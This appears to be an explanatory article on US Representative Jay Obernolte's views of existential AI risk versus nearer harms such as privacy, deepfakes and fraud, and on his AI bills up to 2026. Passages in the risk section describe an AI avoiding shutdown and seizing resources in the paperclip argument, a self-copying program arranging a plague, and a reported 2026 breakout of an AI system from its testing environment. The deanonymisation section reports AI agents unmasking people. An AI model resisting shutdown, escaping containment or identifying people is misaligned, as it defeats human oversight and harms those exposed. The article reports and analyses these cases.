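# Jay Obernolte on existential AI risk and nearer AI harms

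## What has Jay Obernolte said about AI threatening humanity?

Jay Obernolte is a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from California and a leading author of federal bills on artificial intelligence. He studied engineering and computer science at the California Institute of Technology and earned a master's degree in AI at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1997, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025). He gave up a doctorate in AI to run FarSight Studios, the video game company he had started at 20. He entered the House in 2021 after six years in the California State Assembly. In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson chose him to lead a bipartisan task force on AI with Democrat Ted Lieu, which published its report that December. Since April 2026 he has also chaired the Republican Policy Committee,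 which makes him the fourth-ranking House Republican, according to a hostile profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

People fear different things from AI. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control of the future. Catastrophic risk, in general use, means mass death or very large damage short of extinction. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July 2026, has its own definition, with thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Near-term harms are those that present systems already cause or help people cause, such as deepfakes, fraud, misinformation and loss of privacy. Someone can worry about one of these without worrying about the others. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed a 2023 statement on "the risk of extinction from AI",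 then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not expect extinction but thought the danger comparable to pandemics and nuclear war.

### The evil robots, 2023 to 2025

Obernolte's best-known comment on the subject came in spring 2023, when he said in a Fox News segment, *Foreign adversaries are going to develop AI for a competitive advantage*, that evil robots with red laser eyes were "not what keeps me up at night". He worried instead about a Chinese-style surveillance state and corporate monopolies built on large stores of data. He was responding to an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies. The letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk, called on AI laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments". It asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete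 and replace us", as quoted by Brookings, and whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization".

Two fuller statements followed on 16 and 17 May, according to the *Media* page of the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The first was an op-ed in The Hill, *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*. He wrote that films, sensational news and "our own worst imaginations" had supplied two pictures of AI danger, the robots and a nuclear apocalypse started by "sentient computers seeking to destroy humanity". He called the real risks "far more abstract, but still equally concerning". The challenges he foresaw over the next decade ranged from intellectual property to foreign attacks on critical systems. He did not list AI escaping human control, though he said other challenges would undoubtedly emerge.

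The second was a Washington Post profile, which the Press Herald also ran. By then he had used the line about robots "many times". The Post also reported that he ranked privacy, antitrust and the manipulation of behaviour above "the hypothetical notion of AI ending humanity". This is the closest he came that year to stating a position on extinction itself, rather than on robots, though the wording is the newspaper's.

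In the same interview, Obernolte discussed ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text how to plausibly continue whatever a user types. He insisted that such programs were not self-aware. "There is no there, there," he said. Like others in the field, he compared them to parrots, whose sentences can be amazing, though "no one pretends that the parrot understands what it's saying". He acknowledged that some companies, including OpenAI, were openly trying to build programs smarter than people. "It's something that, frankly, we're going to struggle with," he told the Post. He meant that people would struggle with the meaning of words like "intelligence" and "sentience" and with how to deal with such programs, and the interview did not cover whether people could control them.

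He put the technical point more strongly in a June 2023 essay for the magazine of The Ripon Society, a Republican policy organisation. He wrote that AI was "fundamentally still just software" and that these systems "can still only do what we tell them to do". He thought people should view them no differently from the apps on their phones.

In January 2024 Obernolte told Fox News flatly that AI is "not going to lead to an army of evil robots", though without care it could have "very negative consequences for society". He repeated the point at a Ripon Society dinner, probably held between late February and mid-April 2024, and named *The Terminator* as the source of the image. His more important remark that evening was that AI, because it makes people more productive, could also "enhance the productivity of people that do not mean well". The Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of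 Artificial Intelligence* dates the dinner only to a Monday evening, but it mentions his leadership of the task force, which was created in February 2024, and the society's news list from about mid-April onwards omits the event.

He was still using the image that November. In WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), he said that if you asked average Americans about the worst AI could do, they would describe something from a *Terminator* film, because decades of science fiction had "informed or misinformed" the public. In an Orange County Register profile from the same year, which appears in Orange County Coast's *Rep. Jay Obernolte is driving the AI conversation in Congress*, he distinguished valid public fears, such as lost jobs and disinformation, from fears that don't worry regulators, such as *Terminator*-style robots.

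In 2025 he talked more about regulatory design. In February he called AI's risks "highly contextual", in remarks that appear in the Franklin Center's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025). A program that would be unacceptably risky in a medical device might be harmless in a video game. This reasoning works well for a faulty diagnosis but fits loss of control badly, because the danger there would come from the system itself, whatever its use. In October he gave a long interview for The AI Policy Podcast's *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation* (2025). Its outline covers his career, the task force, competing designs for regulation, and federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. No segment is devoted to loss of control or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, though he may have mentioned them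 in passing.

### Why he rejected a pause

Obernolte gave his fullest response to the pause letter in a Fox News interview about a week after it came out. He raised several objections, which do not all depend on the same view of the danger.

He first objected that even the "deep thinkers" who signed lacked a clear understanding of "exactly what they fear about AI", and he wanted Congress to name a harm before regulating it. This was partly fair. The signatories did name an outcome, the loss of control of civilisation, but they put it as a question and the passage doesn't describe how it would happen, so a legislator could not easily draft a statute to prevent it.

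His other objections were practical. He argued that a pause would bind "the rule followers", while unscrupulous developers continued for profit and foreign adversaries for advantage. He also said Congress's authority to order a halt was "really quite limited", though he does not appear to have explained the legal basis for this. The argument about rivals is his strongest, and it holds even for someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, because China could catch up if the United States stopped alone.

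Obernolte's argument is against the United States stopping alone, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. If the danger is real, a rival who keeps building makes it worse, and the natural response would be an agreement with that rival. Beall (2025) argued in written testimony to Congress that the United States is in two races with China, a familiar one for commercial and military advantage and an unprecedented one towards superintelligence. Obernolte's reasoning suits the first race, but reaching superintelligence before China would be worth little if the United States could not control it.

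### Do his reasons hold up?

Obernolte gives three reasons for dismissing the robot scenario: it comes from films, language models do not understand anything, and the benefits of AI probably far outweigh its downsides.

Obernolte has a point about the films, since people who worry about AI sometimes invoke them too. At a June 2025 hearing, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to warn his colleagues about "a rogue AI army", according to the transcript (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). But a scenario's origin in film doesn't show whether it could happen, and Obernolte's line rebuts the version of the worry that is easiest to rebut. The people he was answering in 2023 had not described a scenario from the films. The pause letter's passage about replacement and lost control doesn't mention robots, and neither does the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023.

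Dismissing the idea of a robot army also leaves other dangers unaddressed. People could use AI to help make weapons or attack computer networks without any machine rebelling. Obernolte partly conceded this in his remark about people who do not mean well, and at a January 2026 hearing transcribed by Tech Policy Press, he called AI-enabled cyberattacks "a growing threat." Humans could also lose control of an AI that exists only as software. In The Spectator's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, describe a superintelligent program that could copy itself so widely that nobody could switch it off. It could email instructions and payment to a laboratory, which would then make a plague that only the program could cure. This scenario may seem far-fetched, but people would do the physical work in it, so the absence of laser-eyed robots does not refute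 it.

In his op-ed, Obernolte wrote of *sentient* computers wanting to destroy humanity, and in an interview the next day he denied that chatbots are self-aware. Together, these statements suggest an argument that AI without awareness can't have malice and so won't take over. He never made that argument explicitly, and the parrot comparison came up in a conversation about self-awareness, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to him. The argument is weak in any case, because the standard case for worry, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, doesn't involve malice. One example is a very capable system that someone gives the goal of making paperclips.

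1. The system plans and acts to bring about as many paperclips as it can.
2. Its goal omits nearly everything else that people care about, because its makers described what they wanted incompletely.
3. More material and more energy mean more paperclips, and a system that has been switched off makes none. So the best plans involve taking resources and avoiding shutdown.
4. If the system is capable enough, those plans work, and people lose what they need to live.

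None of these steps involves consciousness. As Butterick, in *Domination*, summarises Bostrom, an AI "doesn't have to acquire evil sentience to consume the planet". The argument does depend on the AI being capable and acting towards a goal. Obernolte's assurance that AI systems only do what we tell them to do is therefore not very reassuring, because the paperclip machine is doing exactly what its makers told it to.

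The assurance is also less accurate now as a description of AI. When the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, it included a statement from a supporter who said that a leading AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems "it was never supposed to touch". Perhaps that system understood nothing, in whatever sense Obernolte meant in 2023, but it still got out. A parrot that understands nothing is harmless because it can only talk, so the comparison stops being useful once a program can act on other computers. Accounts of his 2024 appearances at the Ripon Society and on WTOP and Fox News still mention the robots but not the parrot.

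His third reason, given in the op-ed, is that AI's benefits "will likely far outweigh the costs". He likes to compare AI with the printing press, the internet and the textile mills that the Luddites burned. Earlier cancer detection and less poverty are large benefits, and delaying them would do harm. But in each of his examples, people survived the disruption and could adapt and eventually gain from it, which extinction would not allow. Weighing extinction against the benefits requires at least a rough idea of how likely it is, and Obernolte has no probability of takeover or extinction on record, nor a date by which he expects AI to surpass people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes estimates from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts it at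 over 10 percent within the next decade. Obernolte's judgement about costs and benefits probably holds if the true chance is one in a million, but at one in ten it would need an argument that he has not made.

A better defence of his conclusion than the parrot comparison is that capability alone does not show that a system will seek power. The third step of the paperclip argument assumes a machine that pursues one goal without limit, but a very able system might instead work within the bounds of a task and stop when told. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, holds roughly this view. He puts the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, according to a summary by Wiblin, yet he is on record in an interview with 80,000 Hours as thinking it fairly unlikely that such a system would become an enemy of humanity. On this view, the July 2026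 breakout is evidence of poor containment, and a single escape from a test does not show a general drive for control. That seems right, though the escape is also the sort of behaviour the pessimists predicted. The interviewer told Ball that how plausible people find loss of control is often the best single predictor of their views on AI governance. In his published remarks from 2023 to 2025, Obernolte did not argue for or against the plausibility of loss of control.

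## Which AI harms does he put first?

Obernolte puts privacy first. In his May 2023 op-ed in The Hill, he wrote that Congress must "first and foremost" create guardrails around the data that AI systems learn from. In his 2024 speech to The Ripon Society, after dismissing the idea of evil robots, he listed privacy first among the things that do keep him up at night. He was still raising the issue in April 2026, when he complained in *Rep. Obernolte Issues Statement Following Release of the SECURE Data Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that a patchwork of state laws left consumers "without uniform protections".

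The order of the other harms changes, mostly with the timing of events. In March 2024, with an election coming, he told Fox News that election disinformation was a short-term priority. He contrasted such problems with "medium-term and long-term threats that don't need to be acted on immediately", without naming any of those threats. So he seems to rank harms by urgency at least as much as by severity. He does not quantify the harms in these remarks, so it is unclear whether the ones he names first are also the largest.

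### From scattered data to a profile

Obernolte's word for the privacy danger is re-aggregation, which means joining scattered or anonymised data back into a profile of an identifiable person. He told Fox News in January 2024 that AI could "pierce through digital data privacy" and then use the rebuilt data to make "behavioral models". His account has four steps:

1. Someone joins sets of data that different organisations collected separately.
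2. The combination of details points to one person, even where the original records carried no name.
3. Software uses that person's history to build a model of how he or she behaves.
4. Whoever holds the model uses it to influence the person's choices and, across many people, public opinion.

The first two steps need little information. Suppose a pharmacy sells its prescription records without names but with each customer's ZIP code, sex and date of birth. One customer is a woman in a ZIP code with 10,000 residents, about 5,000 of them women. If birthdays fall evenly through the year, about 14 of those women share hers (5,000 ÷ 365). If their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, the expected number who were also born in the same year is 14 ÷ 80, or about 0.17, so there is roughly an 84 percent chance that no other woman in the ZIP code has her date of birth. Anyone with a list that includes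 names and the same three facts, such as a voter roll, can probably find her record and read her prescriptions.

Real populations are less evenly distributed than this, but the answer is about the same. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's well-known estimate that ZIP code, birth date and gender uniquely identify 87 percent of Americans.

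That arithmetic doesn't require AI, and the Washington Post profile in the Press Herald pointed out that the problem long predates chatbots. Language models can do the same thing cheaply with ordinary writing. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. It correctly named 226 of them, or 67 percent, and about nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but hardly anyone would pay for hours of work to identify a stranger.

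These users had not tried hard to hide, so the success rate for people who guard their anonymity is probably lower. The same caution applies to *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), which used 822 artificial interviews generated from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best systems identified 47 to 48 percent of the subjects. Standard anonymisation did not help much. When Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of transcripts whose subjects the systems could identify, at least one system still identified the subject in 85 percent of them. Instructing the systems to respect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75 to 22 percent. But in 37 percent of the answers that withheld a name, the system had already found it during its search.

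Obernolte was right about re-aggregation. He called it a danger well before these experiments, which suggest that removing names from a document now protects its subject much less than most people assume. The harm doesn't depend on his last two steps, because a stalker who learns who is behind an anonymous account doesn't need a behavioural model.

### Does the profile change anyone's mind?

It is much less certain that a detailed profile of someone makes them easier to influence. If it made persuasion far more effective, messages that an AI tailors to each reader should clearly work better than one generic message. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested this with four kinds of AI persuasion. All four changed people's attitudes, but the researchers did not find that tailoring the message, or letting people discuss it with the AI, worked much better than the generic message.

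AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations among 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

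The AI seems to have won by supplying more information faster. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. This mechanism differs from the one Obernolte fears because it requires no stolen data about the other person.

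The participants in those conversations had also agreed to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to covert manipulation. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- The first group used a chatbot for eight weeks that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.
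- The second used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect was probably smaller because people don't often ask their chatbot about economic policy, and the chatbot can't make them ask.

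I would not read this as a full acquittal of AI influence, and neither should Congress.

A one-point shift can decide a close election, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of a conversation's persuasive effect remained a month later. Obernolte's example in the op-ed was TikTok, which he feared would use Americans' data to "shape and manipulate public opinion". A feed that selects what someone watches for hours a day works differently from a chatbot that answers questions, and none of these experiments tested a feed.

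Still, the evidence weakens his claim about influence more than it supports it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects of highly persuasive AI should be visible by now, because campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to it, but finds no evidence of them outside studies. This absence is only moderate evidence because covert campaigns are hard to observe, but it is consistent with the small effect that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured.

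### Misinformation and deepfakes

Obernolte usually mentions misinformation right after privacy. His fullest explanation of why it matters came in the March 2024 interview, where he said that false information about candidates "could be a threat to people's trust in our democracy". He said less about how much misinformation AI would produce or how many voters would believe it.

He has talked about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, mainly in terms of how hard they are to regulate. In November 2024 he told WTOP that everyone could agree that faking a politician's words was bad, but that the law was hard to write. He said that if an opponent published an AI image of Darth Vader with an arm around him, the opponent would call it parody, and free speech would protect it. He thought the main question was whether a reasonable person would believe the picture. That test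 works for the Darth Vader image but is less useful for a plausible recording of a candidate with a small "satire" label that many listeners will never see.

He also opposes one popular remedy, a rule that AI-generated content must carry a watermark. At a January 2024 event (Washington AI Network, *House AI Caucus Vice Chair Rep. Jay Obernolte and Rep. Kevin Mullin*, 2024), he called the idea "very misleading" because "everyone will follow the law except for the malicious actors". People would come to trust whatever lacked a mark, including the most dangerous fakes. He preferred to watermark authentic content, so that viewers would be suspicious of anything without a mark. His objection is good, but his alternative has a similar weakness, since viewers might distrust a bystander's genuine video of a crime because it lacked a mark.

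Obernolte treated elections as the pressing problem of 2024, but deepfakes seem so far to have done less damage to them than many people predicted. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in testimony that deepfakes "have not significantly harmed our elections", although experts have warned about them before every election since 2018. Cato is generally sceptical of regulation, however, and a fake that changed a few thousand votes might escape notice.

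Sexual deepfakes are a separate problem because they harm the person depicted whether or not anyone believes they are real. Obernolte has said little about them in interviews. But in January 2025 he told Bloomberg Government that non-consensual explicit deepfakes were "affecting young people across the country", and he counted them among his urgent concerns.

### Fraud and cybercrime

Obernolte's remarks on fraud are also brief, and mostly apply his general point that AI makes people who mean harm more productive. In the March 2024 interview, he said that bad people are "going to be bad more effectively with AI" and gave cyber fraud as the example. That November, he included it in what he called the "parade of horribles" that his task force was studying.

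The FBI counted losses involving AI for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025, which listed 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Scammers used AI to clone voices, invent social media profiles and forge identity documents. Losses from all the internet crime in the report came to about $21 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, so the AI cases account for roughly 4 percent. The average AI complaint involved about $40,000, around twice the average for all complaints.

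The true figure is probably higher. A victim who hears a grandchild's voice on the phone may never learn that software produced it, and the FBI said losses from AI-assisted fraud could be understated, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion, but the FBI could confirm AI's involvement in only $632 million of that. There is only one year of data, so nobody can calculate a trend yet.

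In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm ask people for real donations to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective. Giving to a well-known charity is not the same as falling for a scam, but a criminal also needs to persuade strangers to hand over money, and AI removes the need to hire people to do it. Of the worries on Obernolte's list, fraud has the best evidence of large financial losses already occurring, so it probably deserves a higher place than he gives it.

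### Data and research in a few hands

Obernolte worries about concentration in both data and research. His op-ed warned of "monopolies on digital data collection", and he told the Post the same week that large technology companies might hoard the data that AI learns from. He told Fox News in January 2024 that the "cutting-edge research is done behind closed doors by companies", and he made almost the same complaint to Bloomberg Government a year later. He wants universities and small firms to have access to shared computing resources.

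He is concerned about research because training models is expensive. In March 2024 he said training a large language model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far beyond a university department's budget, and he expected the cost to rise steeply. Access to finished models is less concentrated. Two of the five best performers in Wen and Li's tests were open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

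That openness puts two of his aims in conflict. It reduces the power of a few companies, but it also makes re-aggregation harder to stop, because no company is in a position to refuse a user's request to unmask someone. His proposed privacy rules could strengthen the companies whose power worries him if the rules are costly to follow. He told WTOP that Apple and Google have plenty of lawyers to deal with regulation, while "two guys trying to start the next Google in a garage" do not.

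### Children and chatbots

Children's use of chatbots is a later addition. He did not include it in the lists of dangers he gave to The Hill, Fox News, the Ripon Society or WTOP in 2023 and 2024. His April 2026 interview for So Does It Matter, *Straight Talk One-On-One With Rep. Jay Obernolte*, did cover it, with just under four minutes of more than half an hour spent on children's online safety and parental control.

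*The KIDS Act*, a page on his office's website, is more specific. It groups chatbots with social media and online games as technologies that "can pose substantial risks to kids". The dangers it addresses include sexual exploitation, deceptive professional advice and children not realising that they are talking to a machine. It gives no figures for how often these happen. His draft AI bill of June 2026 did not mention children, but a spokesperson told The Daily Signal that he intended to protect them through separate legislation (*Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

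## How did this ranking shape his legislation before June 2026?

Obernolte's view of risk shaped his bills through one rule, that lawmakers must name a harm before they regulate it. "What are we afraid might happen?" he asked in his spring 2023 interview with Fox News about the pause letter. A year later he told The Ripon Society that government's role was to "mitigate against consumer harms", and that Congress could write rules once it agreed which harms to prevent. In practice this rule favours present dangers over future ones, because a legislator can describe fraud or a leaked medical record from cases that have already happened. Human extinction has no past cases, so the rule tends to delay legislation on it, however likely it is.

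Most of his preferences about how to regulate follow from the same rule. A law meant to prevent a particular harm should address the outcome, not the tool. For example, fraud law already covers a thief who clones a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account. Obernolte argued for judging outcomes in a January 2026 podcast, UCR School of Public Policy's *Bridging Silicon Valley and Washington* (2026). He also used examples from healthcare and transportation to defend sectoral regulation, in which the agencies that already oversee a field, such as medicine or aviation, also regulate AI within it. A general AI regulator would have to learn what a medical regulator already knows about how a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient.

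He also prefers many small bills to one large one. He told the Ripon Society that AI changes so quickly that it would be "a fool's errand" to pass an AI Act and consider the job done. He proposed ten bills that year, ten the next and ten the year after. He thought the European Union was making this mistake with its AI Act. In 2023 he complained instead that the European bill would make developers apply for permits before anyone understood why they were regulating. This was not quite fair, because the AI Act bans several specific practices, including social scoring, which is close to the Chinese "loyalty scores" that Obernolte warned about in the same interview.

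He makes a similar argument against a new AI agency. Giving regulators a set of vague fears, he said, would only be "shifting responsibility from the legislative branch to the executive branch", and he doubted that a bureaucracy would think about them any better. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who later led the AI task force with him, argued for a dedicated federal agency in The New York Times in January 2023 because it could act faster than Congress, employ experts and reverse its own mistakes. Lieu proposed that a commission first work out what the agency should regulate. This partly answers Obernolte's objection, because the commission could have identified the harms before any regulator started work.

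Obernolte and Lieu both argue from the speed of AI, and the choice between their plans depends on how much Congress can get done. Obernolte's plan needs Congress to keep passing bills, while Lieu's mainly needs it to pass one. Congress has passed far fewer than ten AI laws a year. That favours Lieu's plan, though an agency that can act quickly can also be quick to make bad rules.

### A privacy law that has not passed

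Obernolte ranked privacy first and turned to it first as a legislator. In spring 2023, he hoped a bipartisan privacy bill could start moving in the House by summer. Under the bill, people would learn what data companies collected about them and have some control over its use. He thought this would do much to stop AI from piecing together private information.

The next serious attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act, failed in 2024. Negotiations broke down over several provisions, including preemption, according to R Street Institute's *Congress Has a Fresh Chance to Pass a Comprehensive Data Privacy Law*. Some critics thought the bill's many exceptions left the states too much room to regulate.

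Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee then started again. Their chairman set up a privacy working group in February 2025, and its work became the SECURE Data Act in April 2026, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*. Obernolte took part in that effort and was an original cosponsor, according to the text of the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). All 11 sponsors were Republicans. The bill was still in committee at the end of August 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026).

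The Act would replace nearly two dozen state privacy laws with what Obernolte's office called "a strong national standard". But the privacy group EPIC told Congress, in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, that the bill's standard would be weaker than the weakest state law and that no state could exceed it.

The director of California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, told Congress that the federal bill would cancel rights under the state's Delete Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Opposes ‘Weaker’ Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). The act lets residents use a single tool to ask data brokers, the firms that collect and sell personal information, to delete their records. The tool opened in January 2026, and more than 280,000 Californians had used it by late April, according to CalPrivacy (2026).

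Brokers' files supply data for re-aggregation, so Obernolte is backing a bill that would weaken one of the few laws aimed directly at the harm he ranks first. He could reply that the bill would give new rights to residents of the more than half of states that have no such privacy law. A federal law that set a minimum and let California go further could also provide that benefit, but businesses would then still face different rules in different states, which is the problem he wants preemption to solve.

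### Research, deepfakes and the task force

The CREATE AI Act addresses his worry that advanced research is moving inside a few companies. It would make the National AI Research Resource permanent, giving researchers a shared pool of computing power, data and software. The National Science Foundation began running the resource as a pilot in January 2024. An earlier version of the bill cleared the House Science Committee that September (Axios, 2024), but Congress did not pass it.

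Obernolte introduced the current version in March 2025 with the Democrat Don Beyer. The committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) shows no further action by early September. This bill fits his rule best of all his bills because it identifies a problem and offers a limited remedy that both parties support. It probably wouldn't let a university train a rival to the largest models, but more academics could study and test advanced systems.

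The task force he led with Lieu had 24 members, half from each party, and consulted more than 100 experts. Its December 2024 report recommended "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework", as quoted in Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. The report has chapters on data privacy, national security, and content authenticity, which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media. It has no chapter on catastrophic or existential risk.

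The report's chapter on open-weight models does cover chemical, biological and nuclear threats, though the task force found only limited evidence for restricting such models. The task force also recommended "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, according to The Washington Times (2024). In both cases the danger comes mainly from what people might do with AI, which is also how Obernolte describes it. The report closely resembles his own ranking, but he shared the work with 23 colleagues, so it isn't evidence of his views alone.

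In April 2026 he and Lieu combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals, many based on the report, into the American Leadership in AI Act. Most of it concerns voluntary standards, research, education and the government's own use of AI. The summary in *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also lists stronger legal remedies for victims of deepfakes, higher penalties for AI-enabled fraud and impersonation, and support for whistleblowers. Higher penalties for fraud are a clear example of regulating the outcome. The summary includes neither the agency Lieu wanted in 2023 nor a general privacy law.

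This package also departed from the plan for ten small bills a year. Obernolte had written small bills too. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists one of them, the Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act of 2024, among the measures that went into his larger June 2026 draft. He may have turned to packages because single bills were not reaching a final vote. But packages have difficulties too, and this one went to seven House committees. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026) described it as "something of a placeholder" until the next Congress. In early September it was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB8516* (2026).

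The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which addresses a harm on his list, did become law, though he was not its lead sponsor. It requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. The House passed it 409 to 2, and Obernolte was not one of the two opponents. President Trump signed it in May 2025.

### Halting the state laws

That same week, the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The moratorium covered any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and Trump signed the budget without it on 4 July 2025.

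Obernolte defended the proposal in committee, arguing that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce and that entrepreneurs would struggle to follow 50 sets of rules. He also said he hoped the halt would not need to last the full ten years. His concern for small firms is reasonable, because even a start-up with few customers may sell software in every state.

However, counting introduced bills exaggerates the size of the patchwork of state AI laws. Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill* cites at least 550 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but legislatures reject or ignore most bills, and start-ups have to obey only those that pass.

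Many of the state laws at stake dealt with the harms Obernolte ranked highest. Critics told Congress that the moratorium would block rules against deepfakes in election campaigns, which he had treated as urgent in 2024. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, cited laws on revenge porn and insurers' use of AI. She called such laws "the bare minimum", as Revolving Door Project noted. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, defended Tennessee's law against AI copies of artists' voices and opposed any moratorium until Congress passed a replacement. Congress had little to offer as a replacement apart from the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

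Obernolte replied that states could still use general laws against fraud and deception, as long as those laws did not specifically target AI. "The states will be free to do that," he said, quoted in IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. This follows from his preference for judging outcomes, and it works fairly well for fraud. But lawyers at DLA Piper thought the text did not make clear how it would affect general laws. Zeve Sanderson of New York University raised a harder case in Stocktonia, in which a lender's AI sets discriminatory mortgage rates and the state might be unable to enforce a law against it.

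The reply is weaker where AI has created a harm that older laws don't cover. A fake recording of a candidate may not count as fraud if nobody loses money, which is one reason for a state to write a law about election deepfakes. The House exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, which would probably have saved many bans on sexual deepfakes but not civil rules on insurance or automated decisions.

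He also replied that the states themselves were preventing Congress from acting. At a May 2025 hearing he said that state legislators felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and had resisted the federal privacy law for that reason. By his reasoning, a moratorium would prevent the same resistance to a federal AI law. The argument has some merit, since California's privacy agency opposed the next federal privacy bill less than a year later. But the earlier privacy talks also broke down over what the bill should contain. The moratorium would have suspended state protections first, without any deadline for Congress to replace them.

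The moratorium also did not meet Obernolte's own standard for AI rules. He had told the Ripon Society that they must be "broadly bipartisan" and "broadly bicameral", so that a small change in the balance of power would not overturn them. The House passed the moratorium by one vote, as part of a budget bill that the Senate could approve without any votes from the minority party.

The moratorium would also have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against mass casualties and other very large harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and Obernolte does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. State legislators were working on a narrower version in 2025 when Obernolte agreed with the head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, that the country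 needed one federal standard. Because the moratorium would have blocked state rules on both nearer and catastrophic harms, his support for preemption did not depend on ranking one above the other.

By February 2026 he was calling the moratorium "a messaging amendment" that its supporters had never expected to leave committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He had sounded more serious in May 2025, when he told that committee that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of spending $500 million on federal computer systems. That argument was procedural, because the Senate can strip provisions with no budgetary purpose from such a bill.

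His position had also become more moderate in substance. He said the federal government should "go first" and define which areas belonged to the states. He praised Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws because it left some subjects to the states, including child safety and their own purchases of AI. He now hoped to avoid a moratorium and wanted Congress to pass federal rules and preemption "at the same time in the same piece of legislation".

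## Why did he sponsor a bill on catastrophic risk in 2026?

Obernolte needed a Democratic partner to pass federal AI rules and preemption in one bill, and he found one in Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The rules they agreed on mostly concern catastrophic risk, which he had said little about while he was dismissing fears of evil robots. The most likely explanation is a bargain in which Trahan accepted preemption in exchange for oversight of the most powerful models. More capable models probably made the bargain easier to reach.

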